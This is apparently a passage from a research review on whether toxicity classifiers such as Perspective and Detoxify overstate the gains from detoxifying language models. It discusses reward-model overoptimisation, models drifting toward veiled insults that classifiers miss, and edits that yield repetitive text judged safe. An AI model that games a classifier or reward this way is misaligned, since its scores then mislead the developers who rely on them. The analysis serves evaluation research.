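Averaging the 200 human labels directly would give a standard error of only 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues show that correction beats direct rating only when the classifier is accurate and the prevalence is not too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tried met these conditions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, though one did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. For a rare problem like residual toxicity, the correction saves labour mainly when the developer can measure the error rates once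 and reuse them.

### When the classifiers share errors

The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but probably optimistic. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how, when two medical tests tend to agree more than the patient's true condition explains, each test is less sensitive among people the other has cleared. The same applies to filtered outputs, since the training classifier has already cleared nearly all of them.

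*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the probability that one test clears a case and the other flags it. With equal error rates for both classifiers it becomes

$$p\,[(1-s)s-c_t]+(1-p)\,[(1-f)f-c_h],$$

where $c_t$ and $c_h$ are the covariances between the two verdicts on toxic and on harmless texts. Suppose the correlation between verdicts is $\rho$ in both groups. Then $c_t=\rho s(1-s)$ and $c_h=\rho f(1-f)$, and the whole expression shrinks by the factor $1-\rho$. On text that the training classifier has passed, the scoring classifier behaves as if its sensitivity were $(1-\rho)s$ and its false-positive rate $(1-\rho)f$. At a correlation of 0.5 it catches 40% of the remaining toxic text instead of 80%.

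In every row below, true toxicity after best-of-4 filtering is 2.3% and the true gain is 4.3-fold.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Scoring classifier's flag rate | Measured gain | Corrected estimate of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 1.9-fold | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 5.1% | 2.5-fold | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 3.7-fold | −2.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.7% | 7.4-fold | −4.4% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 512-fold | −6.6% |

The measured gain is smaller than the true gain until the correlation reaches about 0.57, and larger above that. Near 0.57, the scoring classifier gives roughly the right ratio, but only because shared errors happen to offset its false alarms.

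It is hard to say which row describes real toxicity classifiers, but there is one measured case from medicine. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among the ten patients with cancer and 0.48 among the rest. The first test missed one of the ten cancers. If errors were independent, the repeat would have had a 90% chance of catching it, but it missed it too. Ten patients are very few, and a repeat of one test should share more errors than two separately built tests would.

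Studies of language models that act as judges also suggest that they share many errors, though the studies disagree about why. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), by contrast, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of judge and still found correlated errors, so switching to another type does not guarantee independence.

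In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human answer on the same 38 items in a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. According to the paper, this doesn't necessarily mean the judges share a defect, since some items may simply be harder than others. The distinction matters little for filtering, because an insult too subtle for either classifier gets past both. None of these studies measured toxicity classifiers, so they don't give a value of $\rho$ for a pair such as Perspective and Detoxify.

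### When the correction fails

The correction is undefined when $s=f$, because the denominator is zero. The classifier then flags toxic and harmless texts equally often, so its flag rate gives no information about the prevalence of toxic text.

Impossible answers, such as the negative estimates in the table, are more useful. At a correlation of 1, the two classifiers are in effect the same one, and the correction gives −6.6%. According to Edwards and colleagues, an estimate below zero means that the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed flag rate. They are incompatible here because the training classifier catches 80% of toxic text in fresh outputs but only 0.7% in the outputs its own filter returns, since the filter has removed nearly everything it could catch. Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve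 target specificity* does for antibody surveys. A developer who did the same would report a model with no toxicity instead of treating the negative estimate as a warning.

A correlation of 0.25 is more likely to mislead because the result looks believable. The corrected estimate is 0.07%, which suggests a gain of about 150-fold. The raw flag rate from the same classifier suggested 2.5-fold, which was too low but much closer to the true gain. The corrected estimate is too low because the correction subtracts the full 5% of expected false alarms, even though the filter has already removed some of the harmless texts that set off both classifiers.

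Error rates can also differ between models for reasons unrelated to filtering. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when prevalence changes, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same, which they consider plausible when the same judge is given the same instructions. This property is valuable for detoxification, which is meant to change prevalence, and some other methods lack it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that proviso and found a case where it fails badly. Two language models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged their answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33 points, with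 a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an $s-f$ of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler shows that any such mismatch produces a bias proportional to $1/(s-f)$, so the same mismatch causes more bias when the judge is weaker.

The invented toxicity classifier is far better than that judge, with an $s-f$ of 0.75, but low prevalence makes its corrected estimate sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate too. If that rate were actually 6% on the filtered outputs and the developer still subtracted 5%, the corrected estimate would be 3.6% instead of 2.3%. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model being compared. For detoxification, that means labelling outputs from both the original and the detoxified model, especially if training against a classifier has changed the kinds of toxic text the model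 writes.

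## How training against a classifier changes its errors

A classifier's error rates are averages over the texts it scores. If a classifier catches all open abuse and no veiled abuse, its sensitivity is 80% when 80% of a model's abuse is open, and 20% when only 20% is. Training a language model against the classifier changes the mix of open and veiled abuse, because it moves the model's outputs towards text that scores low, including abuse that the classifier misses.

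The table applies this to the invented classifier from earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The shares after training are also invented.

| Kind of output | Classifier flags it? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | Yes | 8% | 1% |
| Veiled abuse | No | 2% | 4% |
| Friendly swearing and other harmless text that scores high | Yes | 4.5% | 0.5% |
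| All other harmless text | No | 85.5% | 94.5% |

The flag rate falls more than eightfold, from 12.5% to 1.5%, while toxicity by human judgement only halves, from 10% to 5%. The classifier is unchanged, but its sensitivity is now 20% and its false-positive rate is about 0.5%. A developer who corrected the new flag rate with the old error rates would estimate the toxicity rate at −4.7%.

Training does not always increase veiled abuse like this. If it only removed flagged text, veiled abuse would stay close to 2%. Veiled abuse grows if the classifier scores veiled insults as less toxic than ordinary harmless text. It can also grow on prompts that invite an insult, where rewording the insult may be a smaller change to the model than dropping it.

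### Picking outputs and learning new ones

Best-of-K filtering can make a given kind of text at most K times as frequent as it usually is, because the user can receive that kind only if at least one of the K samples is of that kind. With four samples, a type of veiled insult that makes up one in 10,000 outputs can rise to at most four in 10,000.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Each update starts from the model that the previous update produced, so a type of response that keeps earning high rewards can become more common every time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty on drift:

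$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the veiled insult earns a reward that exceeds everything else's by $9.2\lambda$. Its odds then grow by a factor of about 10,000, and it goes from one output in 10,000 to half of them.

Even this formula only reweights responses the original model could already write, since a response with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model gives some probability to almost any string of words. A response that the original model would have produced once in a billion samples is new for practical purposes, and nobody would have had a chance to check how the classifier scores it.

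### How far a proxy can be pushed

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising so hard against a learned score that performance on the true objective gets worse.

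Measuring this with human raters would have taken a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling (the same procedure as best-of-K filtering) or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

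The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell, and two curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model, for best-of-n on the left and reinforcement learning on the right. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast optimisation pays off at the start, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. (It probably doesn't hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope would be infinite.)

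For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. With invented coefficients $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain is 0.67 for the best of 4 samples, 1.25 for the best of 1,000, which is about the peak, and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. The range of $n$ is realistic even if the coefficients are not, since Gao and colleagues chose their formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it at 60,000. Filtering four continuations involves much less optimization.

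These results complicate the distinction between selecting outputs and training the model. Best-of-n never changes the model, yet it also overshoots when $n$ is huge, because a 60,000-fold cap restricts it very little. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a given $d$ doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Plots of gold score against proxy score looked much alike for the two methods. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

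Gao and colleagues explain the curves by two effects. One is plain noise. If the proxy equals the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, the share of any proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, 80% of the gain is real. This noise shrinks the true gain but never turns it into a loss, so it can't explain why the gold score fell. The researchers attribute the fall to outputs drifting away from the text the proxy was trained on. A proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A toxicity classifier trained on people's comments has this problem from the start, because a language model's outputs already differ from those comments.

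Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation, and more training data also helped. The usual safeguard, a penalty on divergence from the original model, acted like stopping the training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard was itself a model. Gao and colleagues note that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the results may not carry over to people. If the proxy and gold models shared errors, the gold score would have missed some of the damage. The setup also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

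Later work has added detail but still relies on a synthetic judge. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a proxy can deliver grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons it learned from. Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises that score by only about a quarter. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. They leave tests with human preferences to future work. They also cite a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, which found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Other work they cite reduced the problem by combining reward models.

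None of these experiments used a toxicity classifier, so they don't show where the peak lies for Perspective or Detoxify. They do give reason to expect that moderate training against a classifier brings a real improvement, but a smaller one than the classifier measures. How much smaller depends on which texts the classifier gets wrong.

### Veiled hostility and missing context

Most toxicity classifiers score a short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. Such speech is the veiled abuse in the table above. Training against the classifier leaves it in place or makes it more common, so the measured gain is larger than the true gain.

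A classifier can also miss insults when it scores a continuation without its prompt. In an invented example, the prompt is "The new neighbours are immigrants, so" and the continuation is "count the spoons after they visit". The continuation is odd but harmless on its own, and insulting only when read with the prompt.

According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation doesn't mention. The 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts fit easily within that limit, but a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs does not. If Perspective's score were the reward, training would not directly discourage toxicity after the first few sentences, and a final evaluation with Perspective would miss it too.

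Missing context also leads classifiers to flag harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective labels counterspeech (replies that object to hateful remarks) as hateful and too often flags slurs that a group uses about itself. If a model learns to avoid such text, the classifier's scores overstate the percentage-point fall in toxicity, as they did when a filter discarded wrongly flagged text.

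These errors are hard to quantify because the studies that report them often measured something other than toxicity. One study compared Perspective's scores with human coding of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. At the best possible threshold, Perspective's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33. But a tweet can be uncivil without being toxic in Perspective's sense, so some of the disagreement comes from the different definitions.

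### Dialect and identity terms

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on what detoxification removes along with toxic text. The researchers applied four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2: domain-adaptive pretraining, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that returns the least toxic of ten outputs. All four relied on Jigsaw's Civil Comments, a set of human-labelled comments. The researchers dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic.

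They first measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on three kinds of harmless tweets: tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African-American English, and tweets with identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A model that has only unlearned toxicity should predict all of these about as well as before. Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. Raising GeDi's strength widened the gap between dialects. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and under the strongest detoxification it was almost 400 times as high.

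Some of the general rise occurs because the methods were trained on comments and tested on tweets. That doesn't explain the gap between the dialects, because both versions of each tweet have the same content. The researchers also used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless, which may have removed some harmless tweets in African-American English that Perspective wrongly flags. If so, the test understates the damage.

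Crowdworkers then compared each detoxified model's continuations of 100 prompts, half in each dialect, with those of the original GPT-2. Three workers judged each pair. They found all the detoxified models less toxic than the original, but they judged every model less fluent except the one trained with domain-adaptive pretraining. Over 80% also judged GeDi's continuations less on topic. Quality was consistently lower on the African-American English prompts, where workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often as on the other prompts.

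Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, and the imbalance in identity terms noted earlier arises because many toxic comments attack minorities. Models that learn from such labels steer away from both the dialect and the terms. (Welbl and colleagues also examined what detoxification does to identity terms and dialect.)

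These errors again inflate the measured percentage-point fall in toxicity, because part of the fall is harmless text that the classifier had flagged and the model no longer writes. The study doesn't show how large that part is, because the workers compared pairs of texts and did not count toxic ones. But their toxicity judgments do show that detoxification removed more than dialect and identity terms.

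### Insults with "not" in front

A sentence that denies an insult contains the same rude word as the insult. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) tested a sentence from earlier work that ends "you are an idiot", which Perspective scored 0.95. Changing the ending to "you are not an idiot" lowered the score only to 0.80.

Alexiou and Mertoguno also report a much more extreme result. On two sets of negated comments, 800 in all, Perspective scored only 0.3% as non-toxic, about one comment in each set. That would make its false-positive rate on such sentences nearly 100%, but the number is unreliable because of how the sets were built. The researchers took comments from Jigsaw's test data and put "not" in front of selected words, choosing some with a profanity filter and others because Perspective's own score depended on them. They then counted every altered comment as harmless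 and describe no check by human readers. One of the original comments is "Eat shit you stupid fuk", which would probably still be toxic with "not" added in a few places. The researchers themselves mention a comment that still contained many highly toxic words after negation.

Their two best methods reverse the score of each negated phrase, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. They classified 82% to 87% of the comments as non-toxic. These methods naturally do well on this test because both assume that negation means harmlessness.

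The "idiot" sentence is better evidence because it is clearly no longer an insult. False alarms like this overstate the gain in percentage points if training stops the model from writing such sentences. The effect on an average is probably small, since few continuations deny an insult. It could matter more for a chatbot meant to respond to prejudice, because an answer that rejects a slur often has to mention it.

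Small changes in wording or spelling can also lower a text's toxicity score without changing what a reader understands, and a model trained to get low scores could learn to make such changes by trial and error.

### Repetitive and broken text

A model can also score well because it writes worse. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to rewrite toxic training text, then fine-tuned other models on the result. Detoxify helped rank the candidate rewrites and also scored the finished models. For GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on the categories of toxicity that the rewriting covered. Its output also became less varied, with the number of distinct three-word sequences across a prompt's 25 continuations, relative to their length, dropping from 0.46 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that outputs may become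 more conservative or template-like, and that their study lacks systematic human evaluation.

The loss of variety alone can lower the toxicity metric. In the earlier calculation, 25 independent continuations, each with a 2.6% chance of scoring 0.5 or more, gave a toxicity probability of 48%. If the 25 were instead five different texts, each written five times, the average rate would be the same, but the toxicity probability would be 12% because there would be only five chances of a high score. How much this contributed to the result for GPT2-XL is unknown. Detoxify's double role seems to have mattered less than one might suspect. In a smaller test with up to three candidates per text, toxicity probability was 0.28 with the ranking step and 0.26 without it, so most of the improvement there came from how the rewriting model chose its words.

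In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case, which they call pseudo-detoxification. Knowledge editing changes a small part of a trained model's parameters to alter one particular behaviour. The main method they tested, DINM, finds where the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe text differ and changes the parameters there. The aim was to make models refuse harmful requests accompanied by a prompt designed to overcome refusal. An answer counted as unsafe if it went along with such a request, which is a broader category than toxicity. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, judged whether each answer was safe.

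Dong and colleagues edited six models and tested them on 50 requests. They counted unsafe answers and used a separate detector, designed to flag only severe repetition, to count repetitive ones. After editing, unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition (the paper's example is "Car. Car. Car. Car."). Only Qwen2-7B had no noticeable problem.

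The researchers next varied the strength of the edits, using five learning rates and between 1 and 15 editing steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetitive ones. The researchers therefore stopped choosing settings by the safety score and instead used the total number of failures, counting both unsafe and repetitive answers. Even with these settings, when they applied ten edits to the same model one after another, failures fell steadily only for Llama2-7B, while Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive.

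Gemini judged the outputs, but its verdicts did not guide the edits, so the repetition looks like damage from strong edits rather than the result of a search for low scores. Still, a reward based only on such verdicts would be higher for repetition than for an unsafe answer, so training on it could also produce repetition.

Dong and colleagues also had two people label Qwen2-7B's answers to the 100 requests in their larger test set. Each cell in the table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after editing, when the model was edited and tested in the same language. FT-M is a simpler editing method based on fine-tuning.

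| Edit | Unsafe according to Gemini | Unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| DINM, English | 84 → 7 | 88 → 3 |
| DINM, Chinese | 86 → 5 | 90 → 3 |
| FT-M, English | 84 → 31 | 88 → 29 |
| FT-M, Chinese | 86 → 82 | 90 → 82 |

In every row, the human labels showed a larger improvement than the automatic judge's labels. For DINM in English, the number of unsafe answers fell 12-fold by the judge's count and 29-fold by the human count, though these ratios are rough because only 3 to 7 unsafe answers remained. On this evidence, the judge slightly understated the gain. However, the researchers chose Qwen2-7B for the check because it repeated itself least, so the comparison shows that the judge is reliable on readable answers but doesn't show how people would have labelled the broken ones.

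Raters asked only about safety or toxicity would probably have called an answer that repeats "car" safe, because it gives no help with a harmful request and insults nobody. An empty answer would pass for the same reason. The automatic judge's verdict is also correct, so comparing it with people's verdicts can't expose the problem. The measured gain matches the true gain, even though the model is useless. Detecting this requires a separate question about whether the text makes sense. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, found GeDi less toxic but marked it down on topic and fluency.

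## The 2021 DeepMind study: classifier scores against human ratings

In 2021 Welbl and colleagues had people rate text from one language model and seven detoxified versions of it, so gains in classifier scores can be compared with gains in human ratings. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of English web pages. It only continued text and was far smaller than today's chatbots, so the results may not apply to them.

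### Three methods and their classifiers

The researchers used three of the methods described earlier, alone and in combination. Each method relied on a different classifier, and Perspective scored all the results.

| Method | Classifier that shaped the output | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Perspective | Removed training documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, before a new model learned from the rest |
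| Output filter | A BERT model that learned from Civil Comments | Chose among up to four continuations |
| PPLM | A small classifier that learned from Jigsaw's Kaggle comments | Steered the model's choice of each token |

Only the data filter used Perspective for both training and scoring. The other two classifiers were trained on comments released by Jigsaw, though, so they may share some of Perspective's errors.

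The table gives the toxicity probability, by Perspective's scores, for the main versions.

| Version | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
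| All three methods | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter, which used the separate BERT classifier, lowered Perspective's scores much more than the data filter, which used Perspective itself. Reusing the scorer therefore can't explain the largest drop from a single method. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reuse, because only the output filter can discard a bad continuation directly. Isolating it would require filtering the same outputs once with BERT and once with Perspective, and the researchers had deliberately avoided filtering outputs with Perspective.

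On non-toxic prompts, Welbl and colleagues report a 17-fold improvement over the best earlier result, from 0.17 for GPT-2 with PPLM to 0.01. This ratio is very approximate because the 0.01 is rounded and could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. On toxic prompts, they report a sixfold improvement. When the model wrote without a prompt, the three methods together reduced toxicity probability to 0.00. The researchers then asked whether further improvements on the metric were still meaningful, and turned to human raters.

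### Human ratings fell too

Raters judged 300 texts from each version. The researchers included extra high-scoring texts, then weighted the ratings to correct for this. Average human toxicity ratings fell as the methods became stronger, and Welbl and colleagues report a "direct and largely monotonic relation" between these averages and Perspective's. In DeepMind's summary of the study, they write that the improvement in automatic metrics is "largely matched" by human judgement.

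It is harder to say how large the human gain was, because these averages appear only in a plot. The marks on its axes run from 0.05 to 0.35 for people and from 0.06 to 0.16 for Perspective. If the versions at the two ends lie near those marks, the human average fell about sevenfold and the average Perspective score less than threefold. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, meanwhile, fell 44-fold between the unmodified model and the one with all three methods. (For longer texts, like those the raters read, it fell 37-fold.)

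The proportional gain may therefore look too small by Perspective's average score and too large by its toxicity probability. The average score can't fall very far, because even harmless text scores above zero. Toxicity probability counts only prompts with a continuation above the threshold, so it can fall almost to zero while people still find some of the text toxic.

The human averages also have a wide margin of error. About 105 of each version's 300 texts came from the lowest quarter of the score range, and these texts had to represent most of a detoxified model's output. If raters found 5% of them toxic, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

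### A direct test of the loop

Welbl and colleagues give the human averages as numbers for one smaller experiment, which compares the unmodified model with the version whose training data Perspective had filtered at a threshold of 0.05. Perspective therefore both shaped and scored the second model. The prompts were tweets in African-American English and White-Aligned English, and people rated 100 continuations for each model and dialect.

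| Measure | African-American English prompts | White-Aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability by Perspective | 0.72 → 0.22 | 0.59 → 0.14 |
| Average human rating | 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

The average human rating across the two dialects fell 3.5-fold, from 0.105 to 0.03. Toxicity probability isn't directly comparable with this rating, because it depends on the worst of many continuations. If every prompt in a group is equally likely to produce a flagged continuation, the figures in the table imply that the share of flagged continuations fell five- to sixfold.

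The measured gain is thus larger than the true gain, as one would expect if reuse had inflated it. But the human ratings are too noisy to establish the difference. Their standard errors range from 0.02 to 0.04, so the combined figure of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.025. A true value of 0.01 would mean a tenfold gain, and 0.06 would mean less than a twofold one. The fall is a little over two standard errors, so the data are better evidence that there was a gain than of how large it was.

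Perspective also scored the model's output as more toxic after African-American English prompts than after White-Aligned ones, both before and after filtering. Human raters' average scores were similar for the two dialects, so someone comparing them by Perspective alone would probably have seen a problem that the raters did not.

### High scores on harmless text

Human ratings and Perspective scores differed most for texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. When the model had been strongly detoxified, raters judged most of these texts harmless. A chart in DeepMind's summary of the study shows their average human rating dropping to nearly zero while their average Perspective score stays around 0.85.

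The paper gives examples from the version with both filters. An advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95, and a description of a refreshing pale ale scored 0.90. A review of a music app called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81, probably because of the name.

The fall in the prevalence of toxic text would have lowered precision on the detoxified models even if Perspective worked as well as before. A rough calculation shows by how much.

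Suppose that 80% of the unmodified model's high-scoring texts were toxic, odds of 4 to 1. If toxic text then fell from 35% to 5% of all outputs, as the axes of the plot suggest, the odds of toxicity fell about tenfold. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the odds for a high-scoring text would fall by the same factor, to about 0.4 to 1, or a 28% chance of being toxic. Most high-scoring texts would then be false positives, even if the model had not overfitted to the classifier.

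In this calculation, precision would fall to nearly zero only if toxicity fell further or the error rates changed. But with all three methods combined, the researchers had only three texts in the highest score band. If 28% of such texts were toxic, three drawn at random would all be harmless 37% of the time.

### The word "gay"

The content of the flagged texts is better evidence that error rates changed. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all outputs from the unmodified model and in 4.1% of its flagged outputs, meaning those that scored above 0.5. After the strictest data filter, the word appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. The share of flagged outputs containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

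Many of these flags were probably false positives. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

A fall in toxicity alone can't easily explain the jump to 30.2%. If every flagged toxic text disappeared and flagged harmless texts stayed as common as before, the share of remaining flagged texts containing "gay" would be at most 4.1% divided by the share of the original flags that were false alarms. To reach 30.2%, no more than 13.6% of the original flags could have been false, and every flagged text with the word would have to be harmless. The researcher's check makes the second condition implausible.

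The mix of flagged text must therefore have changed. In relative terms, flagged text without the word "gay" shrank about ten times as much as flagged text with it. This may be because prompts about gay people still lead to continuations about gay people, however the training data is filtered.

Perspective's errors did change on a model it had helped to detoxify, but the change makes that model look more toxic than people find it, so it can't have inflated the gain. A blind spot could have inflated the gain only if some low-scoring outputs were toxic. The average human toxicity ratings included low-scoring texts and still fell, which limits how common such outputs could be.

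### How well the scores ranked the texts

Welbl and colleagues also calculated how closely each classifier's ranking of the texts matched the human raters' ranking. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Version | Perspective and people | BERT and people |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
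| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.17 when the researchers combined the two filters. Adding PPLM, which should have made detoxification stronger, brought it back to 0.49. With 300 texts per version, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. Perspective's agreement with people therefore did not steadily decline as detoxification got stronger.

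We would expect some decline even if the classifier's errors hadn't changed. When nearly all the texts are harmless, their ranking depends mostly on small differences, about which people also disagree. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The two columns also allow a rough test of whether a classifier ranks text less well after helping to select it. With the strictest data filter, which used Perspective, Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell by 0.19 and BERT's by only 0.05, which is consistent with such an effect. With the output filter, which used BERT, Perspective's correlation fell by 0.14 while BERT's rose slightly, the opposite of the expected pattern.

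The filter's low threshold may explain this, since a text that BERT scores above 0.01 gets through only when all four attempts have failed the filter. Those texts probably come from the most provocative prompts and are often toxic, so BERT's scores would still be informative. The comparison between columns is also imperfect, because the researchers used Perspective's scores to choose which texts people rated.

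Perspective ranked some texts poorly even before any detoxification. For the unmodified model's continuations of non-toxic prompts, the correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings was between 0.00 and −0.11 within each of the three score bands above 0.25. For toxic prompts, the correlation in the top band was 0.65, and it fell to 0.13 after the strictest data filter. The groups are small, but these results suggest that detoxification caused only part of the disagreement about high scores.

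### A metric with little left to measure

In DeepMind's summary, Welbl and colleagues write that automatic metrics may have reached "an exhaustion point". Once only one non-toxic prompt in a hundred produces a flagged continuation, and most flagged texts are harmless, a further fall in the score is weak evidence that the model has become less toxic. A developer could lower the score further by making the model less likely to mention gay people. The researchers say it is unclear whether further optimisation would reduce toxicity as people judge it or only worsen the side effects.

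That conclusion is much narrower than saying that detoxification failed. The Next Web (2021), a technology news site, called the results "discouraging" and quoted the paper's findings about side effects and disagreement between the classifier and human raters. "Discouraging" is a fair description of the side effects, but people did find the detoxified models less toxic. The study gives no reason to think that only the scores improved while the models stayed nearly as toxic as before.

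Once Jigsaw shuts Perspective down, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring. People could still rate the same texts again, which would help more than rescoring them because the main uncertainty is about the average human ratings.

### What the filter removed

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores can't be used to detect what its own filter removed. Welbl and colleagues looked for this using the model's loss instead, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A higher loss means worse prediction.

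Under the strictest filter, the loss on C4 rose from 2.37 to 2.66, close to the 2.62 of an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses long passages to predict text, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Part of the higher loss is intended, because a model that has learned less about toxic language should be worse at predicting it. The loss rose by 0.9 on documents that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, but it also rose by 0.17 on documents that scored below 0.1.

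The raters hardly noticed this damage. Every version scored 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1 for both grammar and comprehensibility, although the researchers had removed PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the rating. Broken text is therefore unlikely to explain why people found the detoxified versions less toxic.

The loss rose more for some groups of people than for others. The unmodified model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-Aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. This agrees with what Xu and colleagues found for other detoxification methods. Perspective probably contributed to the wider gap, since it scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-Aligned English tweets.

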